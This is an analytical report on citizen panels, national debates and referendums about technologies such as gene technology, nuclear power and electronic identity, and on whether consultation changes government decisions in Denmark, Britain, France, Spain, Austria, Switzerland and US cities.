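The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, developed the format in the late 1980s. It adapted a 1977 American procedure in which experts assessed medical technologies, as Hendriks explains in *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (2005). In the Danish version, ordinary citizens made the assessment and experts answered their questions. The Board held more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of participation projects.

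The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, which argues for bringing the method to the United States, describes the steps most fully. The Board first picked a topic that parliament was about to debate. It avoided very narrow topics, such as the toxicity of a single chemical, and very broad ones, such as a national environmental strategy. It then appointed a steering committee, which might include an academic, an industry researcher, a trade unionist and someone from a public-interest group.

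The Board recruited citizens by advertising in newspapers or writing to 2,000 people chosen at random. Applicants sent a one-page letter about their background and their reasons for applying. From the 100 to 200 replies it usually received, the Board chose a panel of about 15 people who roughly reflected the population and had no special knowledge of the topic. The panel was not a random sample, because at least nine in ten of the people the Board wrote to did not apply.

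The panel met for two preparatory weekends. On the first, members discussed a background paper with a neutral facilitator and began writing their own questions. The Board used these questions to choose scientists, ethicists and interest-group representatives who could answer them. On the second weekend, the panel read more and refined the questions. Members also helped choose the experts, but from names the planning committee suggested, as Blok notes in *Experts on public trial* (2007).

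The conference lasted four days and took place in the parliament building, before an audience of journalists, politicians and members of the public. On the first day, each expert spoke for 20 to 30 minutes and took questions. The panel cross-examined the experts on the second day, then spent the rest of that day and all of the third writing a report of 15 to 30 pages without them. The citizens looked for positions they could all accept instead of taking a majority vote, a feature that Perko (2025) also stresses, and they recorded any remaining disagreements. On the last day, the experts could correct factual errors but could not comment on the substance. The panel then presented the report at a national press conference.

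The panel therefore controlled its questions and conclusions, but the organisers controlled the topic, the background paper and the list of experts. The choice of experts can greatly affect what a panel learns. In May 2003, Blok attended a conference on environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air so governments can compare them with costs. The economists had trouble defending their methods to the panel, which Blok thinks was largely because they did not reflect on the value judgements in their work. The panel also heard from the economists' critics. If the organisers had invited only economists, the citizens might never have learned that anyone disputed the methods.

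### What changed in Denmark

*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the best-known study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth and used a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public knew about the conferences. He concluded that participation should be "a facilitating mechanism" and not a substitute for the usual way of making policy.

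The Wilson Center reports that the members of parliament Joss interviewed were generally appreciative, and that several pulled conference reports from their office shelves to show him. It also cites 1995 surveys in which about 35% of Danes were familiar with the procedure, a large share for a method of advising parliament. But neither finding is much evidence that the conferences affected policy. A politician can keep a report without changing a vote because of it, and those who agreed to an interview may have been the ones who liked the conferences most.

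The argument that the conferences affected policy depends mainly on a few decisions that followed the early ones. After the first conference, on gene technology in industry and agriculture in 1987, parliament kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme. After a conference on food irradiation in 1989, it decided against irradiating any food except dry spices. The Wilson Center also credits conferences of that period with limits on the use of genetic screening by employers and insurers.

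These decisions matched the panels' concerns and affected spending and products. If the panels caused them, a group of 15 citizens with no formal power had some of the effect that an approval law is meant to have. But the evidence is mostly that the decisions came after the panels, and there is little to show what the ministries and parties had already planned.

Parliament was already cautious about gene technology. In 1986, the year before the first conference, it passed a law banning the release of genetically engineered organisms into the environment, except in "special cases" that the environment minister approved. The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release* described the law as unique, because other countries relied on advisory rules. Even without the panel's advice, parliament might well have refused to pay for engineered animals. The panel may still have helped by showing politicians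 that caution was popular among people who had studied the subject.

Denmark's irradiation decision is similarly hard to attribute to its panel. Ten years later the European Union adopted a list of foods that all member countries must allow companies to irradiate, and it contained only dried herbs, spices and vegetable seasonings. Most of these countries had never held a consensus conference on irradiation. Denmark made its decision earlier, so the panel may have brought it forward, but the policy itself was not unusual.

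In March 1999 a Danish panel of 14 citizens considered genetically modified food. That June, Denmark joined France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg in declaring that they would block new approvals of genetically modified crops in the European Union. France had held a citizens' conference on the subject the year before, but the other three governments seem to have taken the same position without one. Public opposition to these foods was strong in much of Europe at the time and probably influenced the declaration more than the panels did.

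The conferences may also have influenced companies directly. Novo Nordisk, a Danish biotechnology company, reviewed its research strategy in the early 1990s after a panel objected to engineering animals to withstand factory farming but supported genetic engineering to treat incurable diseases. A company can learn from such a report which products people are likely to reject before it spends much on them. Such early changes are as hard to count as the police requests that never reach a council in American cities.

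### Why parliament closed the Board

The Board lost its public funding less than 15 years after Joss's study. In November 2011 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to increase a research reserve by 300 million kroner and to pay for part of the increase by ending the Board's grant. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that abolished the Board, gives the grant as 10.5 million kroner in 2011. Ending it would save about 10 million kroner a year, or roughly 3% of the increase.

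The research minister, Morten Østergaard, told a parliamentary committee that the reason for the closure was the need to find this money. He wrote in *Svar på L 79* (2012) that a fixed state grant to a successor would defeat that purpose, though parliament could still pay the successor for particular jobs. He did not criticise the quality of the Board's work.

In its response to the bill, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the Board (Teknologirådet) said its grant was nominally the same as in 1995, mostly because of a large cut in 2001. With inflation of 2% a year, the same sum would have lost about a quarter of its value by 2011. The Board also argued that the bill would save less than it appeared to, because Denmark would lose income such as the European Union contracts worth 13 million kroner that the Board had signed that year. It had asked the government for an international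 evaluation in both 2010 and 2011, and it now proposed holding one in 2012, before parliament decided the Board's future.

The heads of similar institutions across Europe also protested. EPTA, a network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments, sent the *Open letter to be given to all members of the Danish Parliament* (2011), which called the Board a "frontrunner in public participation". Parliament still abolished the Board in 2012.

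The research reserve may be only part of the explanation. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* says that Danish politics had split more sharply into left and right over the previous decade, which left parties with less use for independent assessments. Requests for parliamentary hearings had fallen markedly over the previous five years. The members Joss interviewed in the 1990s worked in a more cooperative parliament, so their enthusiasm may be a poor guide to what happened later.

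The Board continued as a private foundation funded by commissions and renamed itself Democracy X in 2024, according to EPTA's *Denmark*. It still often works with members of parliament. The public grant had let the Board choose its own topics, but the foundation needs someone to pay for each project. A ministry or company has little reason to commission a project if it expects unwelcome findings.

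### A British debate, a French one and a Swiss panel

By 2002 organisers had held about 50 consensus conferences around the world, according to Blok. Their results depended heavily on what the government wanted from them. Dryzek and Tucker's *Deliberative innovation to different effect* compared conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. It found that Denmark used the panels as part of its ordinary policymaking, which already included many groups. The French state used its panel more to manage the issue, and in the United States organisers outside government used theirs for advocacy.

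Two countries later tried much larger exercises. In 2003 the British government had to decide whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially, and it paid for a national debate called GM Nation?, run by an independent board. Anyone could attend the more than 600 meetings held that summer, and about 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of them said they never wanted the crops grown in Britain. Because campaigners were especially likely to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the general public, who met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about the subject and then met again. They became more worried about the risks as they learned more, though they also saw more possible benefits in areas such as medicine.

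The official evaluators, led by Tom Horlick-Jones, found serious faults in the debate. The organisers had too little time and money, and they reached few people without a strong interest in the subject. When the evaluators surveyed a representative sample of about 1,360 people, 36% opposed genetically modified food, fewer than 15% supported it, and many took neither side. The public leaned against the technology, but much less strongly than the questionnaires suggested. The meetings also ended too early, before the government had published its scientific review or the results of its farm trials, so people discussed the crops without the most important new evidence.

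In March 2004 the government announced that it opposed growing the modified beet and oilseed rape, which had harmed farmland wildlife in the trials, but agreed in principle to one variety of maize. Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned it within weeks because it thought the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic. Britain was left with no commercial modified crop, as most people who returned questionnaires had wanted. But the trials explain the government's decision better than the debate does, because the government refused the crops that had done badly in them and accepted the one that had done well. The debate may have made the conditions on the maize stricter.

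France held a national debate on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, from October 2009 to February 2010. The Commission nationale du débat public, an independent body that usually runs debates on projects such as motorways and power lines, organised the debate and planned 17 public meetings. Opponents, including a Grenoble group called Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, said the debate was a sham because the state had already decided to develop the technology. They shouted down speakers in several cities, and the organisers cancelled some meetings and held others without an audience in the room.

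The protesters' objection to the timing was reasonable, because the government had announced a 70 million euro programme for nanotechnology a few months before the debate started. They could still have used the meetings to argue for stricter rules, and their disruption kept other people from being heard. But they believed that taking part would help the government present its decision as the public's.

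In July 2010 France passed a law that made companies declare the nanoparticles they produce, import or sell. Parliament had already promised such a declaration in a law of August 2009, two months before the debate's first meeting. The debate was therefore not needed to produce the requirement, even though a list of policies adopted after the debate would include it.

Although the public lacked some of the evidence, GM Nation? was more useful than the French meetings because the government still had a decision to make. The French meetings came after the state had settled the main question. Critics of both debates complained about manipulation, but they had better grounds in France.

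Switzerland used the Danish format on a smaller scale. In May 1998 its centre for technology assessment held a "PubliForum" on electricity and society. *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France* compares it with the French conference on genetically modified food held a month later and concludes that the democratic value of such a panel depends heavily on how the organisers frame the issue. There seems to be no record of the PubliForum changing Swiss electricity policy. Swiss citizens need advisory panels less than most, since they can also settle such matters in a binding referendum.

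### Which recommendations do governments adopt?

National panels are too few and too varied for a statistical study of their effects, but local ones are more common. In *Cherry-picking participation*, Font, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed up to 20 proposals from each of 39 participatory processes that Spanish municipalities in Andalusia, Catalonia and Madrid had organised between 2007 and 2011. In 2014 they used official documents, press reports and 162 interviews to find out whether the councils had acted on the proposals, and they did not count a promise to act as success.

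Of the 555 proposals whose fate was reliably known, municipalities had carried out 36% in full and about 32% in part or with changes, and had rejected or abandoned the other 32%. Most municipalities had picked some proposals and left others. Only three of the 39 processes had none of their sampled proposals carried out in full, and only four had all of them carried out in full.

The researchers then used a statistical model to see what distinguished the successful proposals. It estimates how much each feature matters when the others are held constant.

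| Feature of the proposal or process | Chance of full implementation with the feature | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges existing policy | 26% | 42% |
| High cost (compared with low cost) | 24% | 49% |
| Outside funding available | 49% | 31% |
| Full support from both politicians and officials | 46% | 17% |
| Meets all three quality criteria (compared with none) | 45% | 24% |
| Comes from participatory budgeting | 51% | 30% |

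The three quality criteria were trained facilitators, outside consultants and good information for participants. In participatory budgeting, residents help decide how to spend part of the municipality's money. The municipality's size, wealth and previous experience with participation made no clear difference.

Support inside the town hall made the largest difference. Hindsight may partly explain this result, because the researchers did their fieldwork years after the processes. By then officials knew which proposals had succeeded, and some may have remembered giving those more support than they did. But the results for cost and for challenges to existing policy are consistent with this finding, and hindsight is less likely to bias how those features were recorded.

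These figures give a rough estimate of how often participation changed a municipality's policy. About 41 of every 100 proposals challenged existing policy. If each had a 26% chance of being carried out in full, about 11 would be, along with about 25 of the other 59. The municipality could then announce that it had fully adopted 36% of its residents' proposals, though only about a third of those adopted challenged what it was already doing. The estimate is rough because the model's percentages also take other features into account.

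Even 11 in 100 is not trivial, because we would expect almost no challenging proposals to succeed if local governments used participation only to make their own plans look good. Some of the other 25 may also have mattered, since a proposal can fit existing policy and still be one the municipality would never have thought of or paid for. Some of the 11 may have been proposals that politicians already wanted and officials had resisted.

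Governments can select recommendations in this way without being cynical. Suppose a panel on food technology recommends clearer labels, a public information campaign, more safety research and a five-year ban on a profitable product. The first three are easy to adopt, and the ministry may already have drafts of them. The ban would require it to overrule another ministry, face lawsuits from companies and perhaps find a majority in parliament. A minister who starts with the easy recommendations can truthfully say that the government has accepted three out of four, even if the panel cared most about the ban.

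Governments also have a reasonable argument for choosing which recommendations to adopt. Elected politicians have to fund all their policies from one budget and answer to voters for the result, while a panel studies one subject for a few weekends and has no further responsibility. On this view, a government that adopted every recommendation would be giving too much power to 15 unelected people. This is a fair defence of advisory panels as a source of ideas, but it doesn't support the hope that they will stop a government from doing something it wants to do.

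Governments can also shape a panel's recommendations before it meets by choosing the question. European panels on farm biotechnology could often discuss how to regulate the crops but not whether the country should invest in them. A government that limits the question this way can adopt most of the recommendations without giving up anything important.

The Spanish results may not apply fully to national technology panels. Most of the proposals were fairly small and local, and in participatory budgeting the municipality has usually set the money aside beforehand. A panel that wants to restrict a new technology has no such budget, and it will often challenge existing policy at considerable cost to someone. If the same pattern holds, its main recommendations would do worse than the Spanish average.

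### Effects on knowledge, attitudes and action

People who evaluate technology assessment usually look for more than new laws. A European classification published by the Danish Board of Technology (2021) distinguishes effects on knowledge, attitudes and action. An effect on knowledge might be that members of parliament learn about a risk or find out which experts disagree. An effect on attitudes might be that the parties to a dispute come to understand each other's reasons, or that a neglected subject reaches the political agenda. An effect on action is a decision, such as one to pass a new law, start a research programme or change how decisions are made.

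Advisory panels have had more effect on knowledge and attitudes than on policy. The environmental economists in Denmark had to explain assumptions they normally took for granted. The 77 British participants changed their views as they learned more. The Danish Board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A European Commission study in 1991 found that Danes understood and supported their country's biotechnology policy more than other Europeans did theirs. The debates may have contributed to this, but Danes may also have liked the policy or trusted their government more for other reasons.

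One reason for the difference is that organisers can bring about the first two kinds of effect themselves, by informing a panel, publishing its report and inviting journalists. Passing a law requires a majority in parliament, and the panel's report is only one of many things politicians consider. An election or a food scandal may matter far more by the time they vote.

Evaluators can also measure changes in knowledge and attitudes more easily than effects on policy. They can question participants before and after a conference and attribute most of the change to it, because little else would have taught them about gene technology in the meantime. A law may take years, and many groups will claim credit for it. In its response to the closure bill, the Danish Board said that its work on chemicals had led to REACH, the European Union's main law on chemical safety. The Board may have contributed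 an idea, but governments, companies and the European Parliament negotiated that law for years, and the Board was trying to avoid closure when it made the claim. Some of the apparent gap between the panels' effects on knowledge and on policy is therefore due to weaker evidence about policy.

But much of it follows from what parliament asked the Board to do. The 1995 law required the Board to follow technological developments, assess their consequences and communicate the results to politicians and the public to encourage debate. It also favoured methods that directly involved ordinary citizens. It did not require parliament to wait for a panel's report before voting, or to give reasons for rejecting the advice. Parliament could have added either duty without giving up its power to decide. Having to wait would have dealt with the timing problem in the French debate, and having to give reasons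 would have made it easier to see which recommendations politicians had passed over.

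## What happened when voters had the final say on a technology?

The governments that set up citizen panels could pick the recommendations they liked. A binding referendum removes that option, at least for the question on the ballot. Austrian voters stopped a nuclear power plant that was ready to run, and Swiss voters rejected one electronic identity system and later accepted another. But a popular vote can also fail to change the outcome. In Lithuania, 91% of those who voted wanted to keep a nuclear plant running, and the government closed it the next year.

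| Vote | Question | Turnout | Result | Legal force | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, November 1978 | Accept a law allowing the Zwentendorf nuclear plant to start? | 64.1% | 50.5% no | The law failed | The plant never ran, and parliament banned nuclear power |
| Italy, November 1987 | Repeal three legal provisions that helped nuclear power? | 65% | 72% to 81% yes | Repeal | The government closed the country's nuclear plants |
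| Switzerland, June 1998 | Ban genetically modified animals, the release of modified organisms, and patents on them? | 41% | 66.7% no | No change to the constitution | Research continued |
| Switzerland, November 2005 | Keep modified crops and animals off farms for five years? | 42% | 55.7% yes | Constitutional amendment | Parliament kept extending the moratorium |
| Lithuania, October 2008 | Keep the Ignalina nuclear plant running? | 48.4% | 91.4% yes | None, because turnout was below 50% | The plant closed in 2009 |
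| Switzerland, March 2021 | Accept a law on a privately issued electronic identity? | 51% | 64.4% no | The law failed | The government designed a state-issued version |
| Switzerland, September 2025 | Accept a law on a state-issued electronic identity? | 49.6% | 50.4% yes | The law passed | The government postponed the launch |

### Austria's finished nuclear plant

Construction of Austria's first nuclear power plant began in 1972 at Zwentendorf on the Danube. All three parties in parliament supported nuclear power at the time, according to a later motion by three members, *Bundesverfassungsgesetz betreffend die Durchführung einer Volksabstimmung über die friedliche Nutzung der Kernenergie* (Heindl, Köck and Resch, 1985). A protest movement ended that consensus. The government's information campaign, meant to prepare for the plant's opening, gave scattered groups of opponents a reason to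 unite, according to *1978* (Forum Politische Bildung, 1998), a collection of texts by political scientists. The conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977, as the House of Austrian History (hdgö) recounts in *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*.

The Social Democrats, led by Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, could have approved the plant with their own small majority, but they would then have been solely responsible for it. Opponents of the plant had already called for a referendum, the Social Democrats' youth wing also proposed one, and Kreisky agreed. In Austria, a majority in parliament decides whether to hold a referendum on an ordinary law, and this was the first. *40 Jahre Zwentendorf*, by the conservation group Naturschutzbund, reports that the government expected a clear yes, which is probably why it gave voters the final say.

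It lost by about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. If some 15,000 people had voted the other way, the plant could have opened.

The result stopped only the law on the ballot. As Heindl and colleagues pointed out, Austrians who reject a law in a referendum have no say over what happens next, so parliament decided. In December 1978 it banned building nuclear power plants and starting up any that already existed. A year later it resolved unanimously that it would change the ban only after a bill to do so had won a two-thirds majority and then gone to another referendum. In 1999 it put the ban into constitutional law with the *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999).

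This is one of the clearest recorded cases of voters constraining a technology, because the plant was complete and had all its permits, and the government wanted to run it.

### The money already spent

*The unique features about the Austrian people's No to Zwentendorf NPP*, by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, describes "We can't waste all that money!" as the strongest argument for starting the plant. *Kreisky may quit over atom poll*, a newspaper report from the week of the vote, put the cost at $425 million, or roughly 6 billion schillings.

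Economists call this a sunk cost. The money was gone whether the plant ran or not, so having spent it was no reason to run the plant. A sound reason was that starting a finished plant costs much less than building a new one. Austria could have had about a tenth of its electricity for little more than the cost of fuel, staff and waste disposal. In 1984 the government calculated that starting the plant would still save money.

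The plant kept costing money after the vote because its owner did not begin to liquidate it until 1985. *After the referendum*, on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, including maintenance and liquidation. That is nearly twice the 7.2 billion that the owner demanded from the state in compensation, as the Constitutional Court recorded in VfGH. The two sums may not cover the same things, but they suggest that keeping the plant in case Austrians changed their minds was very expensive.

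In a later ruling, VfGH (1986), the court found that parliament did not have to provide for compensation, because the loss fell entirely on public bodies. A private owner might have had a better claim, and a government facing such a claim might be more reluctant to let voters decide.

### Did Kreisky lose the vote for his own side?

Journalists and opponents asked Kreisky whether he would resign if he lost, and he refused to rule it out. Members of the People's Party then campaigned especially hard against the plant, according to hdgö's *1974–1978*. Many people have since concluded that conservatives who favoured nuclear power voted no to get rid of the chancellor.

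PLAGE's *„Kreisky-Effekt“ zugunsten des Nein* disputes this with a survey of 1,500 Austrians from the summer of 1980, in which 52.5% still opposed the plant. Opponents were less likely than supporters to say they would vote. The pollsters thought most of the opponents who would abstain were Social Democrats who did not want to go against their party. If the same was true in 1978, loyalty to Kreisky may have reduced the No vote.

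The survey is weaker evidence than PLAGE suggests. It took place after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, which could have turned people against nuclear power. Among people who were certain to vote, 51.4% wanted to start the plant. Some conservatives may have voted no to hurt Kreisky, while some Social Democrats stayed at home to protect him. We can't tell which group was larger, and the margin was so small that either could have decided the result. Kreisky stayed in office, and the year after the referendum his party won 51% of the vote, its best result ever.

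Supporters of the plant kept trying to reverse the decision. In March 1985, Heindl and colleagues proposed a second referendum in which a yes vote would repeal the ban and a no vote would give it constitutional rank. They argued that the last safety problem, the disposal of nuclear waste, was solved because the Soviet Union had just offered to take the spent fuel. The second referendum never took place, and the owner's shareholders agreed that same month to liquidate the company. A year later, the Chernobyl disaster ended any remaining plans to start the plant.

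### A five-year moratorium that has lasted two decades

Swiss citizens can force a national vote without the government's permission. They need 50,000 signatures to put a new federal law to a referendum, or 100,000 to propose a constitutional amendment. A law passes with a majority of voters, but an amendment also needs a majority of the cantons, the Swiss states.

In 1998, two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected a very broad proposal to restrict genetic engineering. Scientists and drug companies had fought it because it would have stopped research on modified animals. In 2005, a majority of voters in every canton approved a five-year restriction that applied only to farming and exempted research.

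Voters approved the moratorium for only five years, until 2010, and parliament has decided on every extension since. When the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government, proposed the fourth extension, to the end of 2025, it explained that there was still no political consensus on lifting the moratorium. Parliament has since extended it again, to 2030, by which time it will have lasted 25 years.

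The 2005 vote began the moratorium, but it is hard to say how much the vote explains why it lasted. The moratorium would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, so parliament repeatedly chose to keep it. Some members may have feared another referendum, and others may simply have agreed with the policy. Parliament might have been cautious even without the vote, since several European Union governments blocked modified crops around 2000 without asking their voters.

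Newer methods have made the moratorium more controversial. CRISPR, a tool that lets breeders change a plant's own genes at a chosen point, dates from 2012, so voters could not have considered it in 2005. Swiss law counts it as genetic engineering, so the moratorium covers it. In 2022 parliament asked the government to draft rules for approving some of these plants. To qualify, the plants had to contain no genes from unrelated species and have a proven benefit for farming, the environment or consumers, according to the Canton of Zurich (2025). The draft was due by mid-2024, but the government did not open a consultation on it until April 2025, as the industry association scienceindustries (2025) noted.

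Both sides disliked the draft. The Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei (2025), which campaigns against genetic engineering, said the draft would put modified food on people's plates without their noticing, and wanted edited plants to stay under the existing law, with labels. The business federation economiesuisse (*Neue Züchtungsverfahren*, 2026) thought the draft so strict that farmers could hardly grow edited varieties developed in Switzerland. The government's biosafety commission, EFBS, also doubted that the draft would make anything easier in practice, and wanted Switzerland to wait for the European Union's rules and match them.

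Those rules came in June 2026. They distinguish plants whose genetic changes could have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding from plants with more complex changes. *Gentech* (Schuller, 2026) reports that the first group is treated much like ordinary crops. Switzerland has not adopted similar rules. *Für gentechnikfreie Lebensmittel* (SP Schweiz, 2025), a signature sheet, explains that opponents of genetic engineering began collecting signatures in September 2024 for an amendment that would put strict rules in the constitution. They could also force a referendum on any law that parliament passes, whether or not the amendment succeeds.

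### Two votes on electronic identity

An electronic identity, or e-ID, lets people prove who they are online. The Swiss parliament first passed a law under which private companies would issue it. Opponents forced a referendum, and in 2021 nearly two-thirds of voters rejected the law, mainly because of the private companies' role, according to the Swiss federal government's *e-ID Act*.

The second law made the federal government the issuer and changed where the data are stored. Voters in 2021 had worried that companies would hold their personal information. Bär & Karrer's *Switzerland Says Yes to E-ID* (2025) reports that the new e-ID is kept on the user's phone, with no central database. Homburger's *Swiss Voters Approve New e-ID* explains that users can also choose which details to share, so someone proving their age would not need to reveal their address. The e-ID is free and optional.

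Support for the e-ID rose from about 36% to 50.4%, presumably in large part because the redesign dealt with the main objection. Polls had predicted a clear yes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss voters set to abolish rental tax*. But a popular tax cut for homeowners was on the same ballot, and Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters' acceptance of e-ID* argues that it drew conservative rural voters who nearly defeated the e-ID. Le News' *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform* (2025) reported that only about a third of the cantons had a majority in favour, so the e-ID would have failed if it had needed a constitutional amendment.

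The first vote clearly constrained the government. Parliament had approved a private system, and voters made the government start again with a public one. The second vote allowed the government to launch the e-ID, but it still had to build the system. It had planned to launch at the end of 2026. In June it postponed the launch without setting a new date, because advances in AI meant the e-ID needed better protection against malware and deepfakes, according to Netzwoche's *Die E-ID kommt später als geplant* (2026). By October there was a proposal to introduce a slimmed-down version first, as Inside IT's *E-ID to Go* (2026) reported.

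### Why some results held

The Zwentendorf nuclear plant was easy to stop because it was the only one in Austria, only one company had permission to build such plants, and nobody could have run a reactor in secret. Voters could block the Swiss e-ID because the government could not issue it without a law.

Gene editing has made controls on genetically modified crops harder to enforce. Older modified crops contain foreign genes that a laboratory can test for. In ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026), the plant breeder Bruno Studer writes that an edited plant may be identical to one that arose naturally, so nobody can tell from the plant how the change came about. Economiesuisse expects such varieties to reach Swiss shops regardless of the law. The government could still stop Swiss breeders from using CRISPR openly, but for imported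 plants it would have to rely on what foreign breeders disclosed.

A national vote also binds only one country. People in Vorarlberg, in western Austria, campaigned against both Zwentendorf and a Swiss nuclear plant near the border, but an Austrian referendum could not stop the Swiss plant. Lithuania had promised in its EU accession treaty to close Ignalina, so even if turnout had passed 50%, the government would have had to break or renegotiate the treaty to keep the plant open.

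The effect of a vote also depends on what the ballot asks. The Zwentendorf vote was on whether to start a single plant. The Italian questions were about who chose the sites of nuclear plants, payments to the towns that hosted them, and the state power company's projects abroad. None of them asked whether to close the existing plants. The government closed them anyway because, after Chernobyl, voters' intent was fairly clear. Without the recent accident, it might have interpreted the result more narrowly.

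Finally, nuclear power changed slowly. Zwentendorf took about six years to build, and the plant that members of parliament wanted to start in 1985 was the same one voters had rejected in 1978, so the vote was still relevant. Plant breeding changed much more after the 2005 vote, which is why the Swiss now disagree about what the moratorium should cover. The e-ID needed new protection against AI within a year of its approval.

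### Should voters decide?

Critics of referendums argue that most voters know too little about a technology to judge it, and that they may be voting on something else. The dispute about Kreisky and the Swiss tax cut both support this. But Swiss voters seem to have paid attention to what was on the ballot. They rejected a sweeping ban on genetic engineering and later accepted a narrow one, and rejected a private e-ID and later accepted a public one. This is what we would expect if enough voters understood the main features of each proposal, though it isn't proof, because different people voted each time and years passed between the votes. An advisory panel could help voters who don't understand a proposal by publishing its report before the vote.

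Campaign spending might also decide the result. In 1998 the drug companies were on the winning side. In 1978 the opponents of nuclear power won against a campaign that cost millions, according to Naturschutzbund, which also opposed nuclear power. We can't tell how much spending matters from two cases that point in opposite directions, but the 1978 vote shows that the better-funded side can lose.

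The lost benefits are a more serious objection. Austria built a coal and gas power station at Dürnrohr, near Zwentendorf. Coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, so the no vote may have done more harm than it prevented. Opponents could reply that a serious accident so close to Vienna would have been a catastrophe, and that people may reasonably refuse a small chance of one.

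For crops, the loss is harder to estimate because the benefits are still hypothetical. The University of St. Gallen's *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* says new methods could produce varieties that resist drought or disease better. Parliament could lift the moratorium once a useful crop appeared, but breeders have little reason to develop one for Swiss farms while they don't know whether farmers will be allowed to grow it.

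A tiny majority on one day can bind a country for decades. Austria's ban rests on a margin of less than one percentage point, and parliament then chose to make it harder to reverse than an ordinary law, which other countries need not do. Without the referendum, the decision would have fallen to a governing party with a majority of three seats, which was hardly a broader mandate.

Swiss voters have been able to reconsider more easily. Like the San Francisco voters who passed Proposition E, they do not always choose restrictions. In 2017 they accepted a law banning new nuclear power plants. In June 2026 both chambers of parliament voted to lift the ban, and the trade association sgv (2026), which supports the change, expects a referendum on it in early 2027.

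## Does taking part give people control or only lend decisions legitimacy?

A referendum can force a government to change course, but most approval procedures only let residents speak before someone else decides. Some critics think this is worse than having no say. Southerland explains their argument that once police complete the steps an approval law requires, they can answer any complaint by saying that the community vetted the technology. On this view, a hearing that changes nothing still helps the police, because it makes their tools harder to oppose. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a Los Angeles group, would rather work to dismantle police surveillance than build a bureaucracy to oversee it.

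### The "legibility trap"

In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), Srijan Pandey and Devansh Saxena of the University of Wisconsin–Madison argue that consultation often changes little, even when officials are sincere, because of the way institutions record what people tell them. They call this the legibility trap, after James Scott's account of how states simplify society into categories they can administer.

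An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it usually chooses the categories for its records before it meets any residents, in contracts, ethics reviews and reporting forms. These documents have room for attendance figures or worries about data security, but not for the view that the agency shouldn't use the system at all. The agency can truthfully report that it consulted people while leaving out the objection that would have constrained it most. Better-run meetings wouldn't solve this, because the categories would stay the same. A legal duty to consult may not solve it either, since officials would still have to document that they complied.

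Pandey and Saxena tested this idea on 22 documents about a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, face recognition in Detroit, and Oakland's approval law. Most were official papers such as contracts, evaluations and ordinances. For each document, they recorded whether residents were quoted in their own words, where in the text residents appeared, what their input was called, how the decision was justified, and what residents had said elsewhere that was omitted from it. Both researchers coded every document and settled disagreements by discussion, but they did not report how often they had agreed.

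### Who spoke for families in Allegheny County?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool has been in use since August 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool scores the family's risk from data the county already holds. Staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate.

The county called community engagement a "priority" and counted six meetings about the project. But its own evaluation lists the people consulted as agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the documents mentions affected families taking part. Topics at the meetings included whether the tool would collect new data about families. The official documents don't mention a more basic objection, that the tool treats signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. The county's ethics review found it "hard to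 conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate predictor. Accuracy may be a good reason to prefer one tool over another, but it doesn't settle whether poverty should raise a family's score.

This is the strongest part of the study. Caseworkers may know families well, but they don't risk losing their own children if the score is wrong. Staff did later limit the tool's effects, but they did so because they could override the score, not because of the consultation. Pandey and Saxena cite a 2022 study which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, which workers' judgement reduced to 9%.

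It is less clear that the county's paperwork filtered out the objection about poverty. Pandey and Saxena say they included one community-produced document for each case, to compare with the official record, but their list has none for Allegheny. They take the objection from a 2019 study of affected families. Vaithianathan, who co-wrote that study, was also first author of the county's report on how the tool was developed. At least one of the tool's developers therefore knew of the objection by 2019, and the county kept using the tool. The people in charge may simply have disagreed with the families.

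### Detroit's votes on face recognition

Detroit's city council appears to have approved the police's 2017 contract with DataWorks Plus for face recognition. Hicks and White (2019) state that it did in *Policy Division Memorandum on Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition 307.5*, written for the city's police oversight board, and WXYZ's *Detroit City Council votes to renew DPD's facial recognition contract* dates the approval to July 2017. Pandey and Saxena therefore appear to be wrong that the police signed the contract without council approval. They also say that the police signed it without public input.

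Detroit's elected representatives voted on the technology, but apparently without the publicity that an impact report and a hearing are meant to provide, and few residents seem to have noticed. According to Data for Black Lives' *Detroit on a journey to be seen*, an account by opponents, Detroiters learned only in 2019 that police had been using the technology for two years.

In January 2019 the Detroit police sent the oversight board a draft policy. They withdrew it in June for "technical refinements" and said the new version would drop face recognition on live video. The board's staff then recommended banning live use and any use for immigration enforcement, and limiting searches to violent crimes and serious home invasions. Giving up live video changed the terms, although Pandey and Saxena describe the process as producing no change. The police may have had other reasons for giving it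 up, and we don't know how much they had wanted it.

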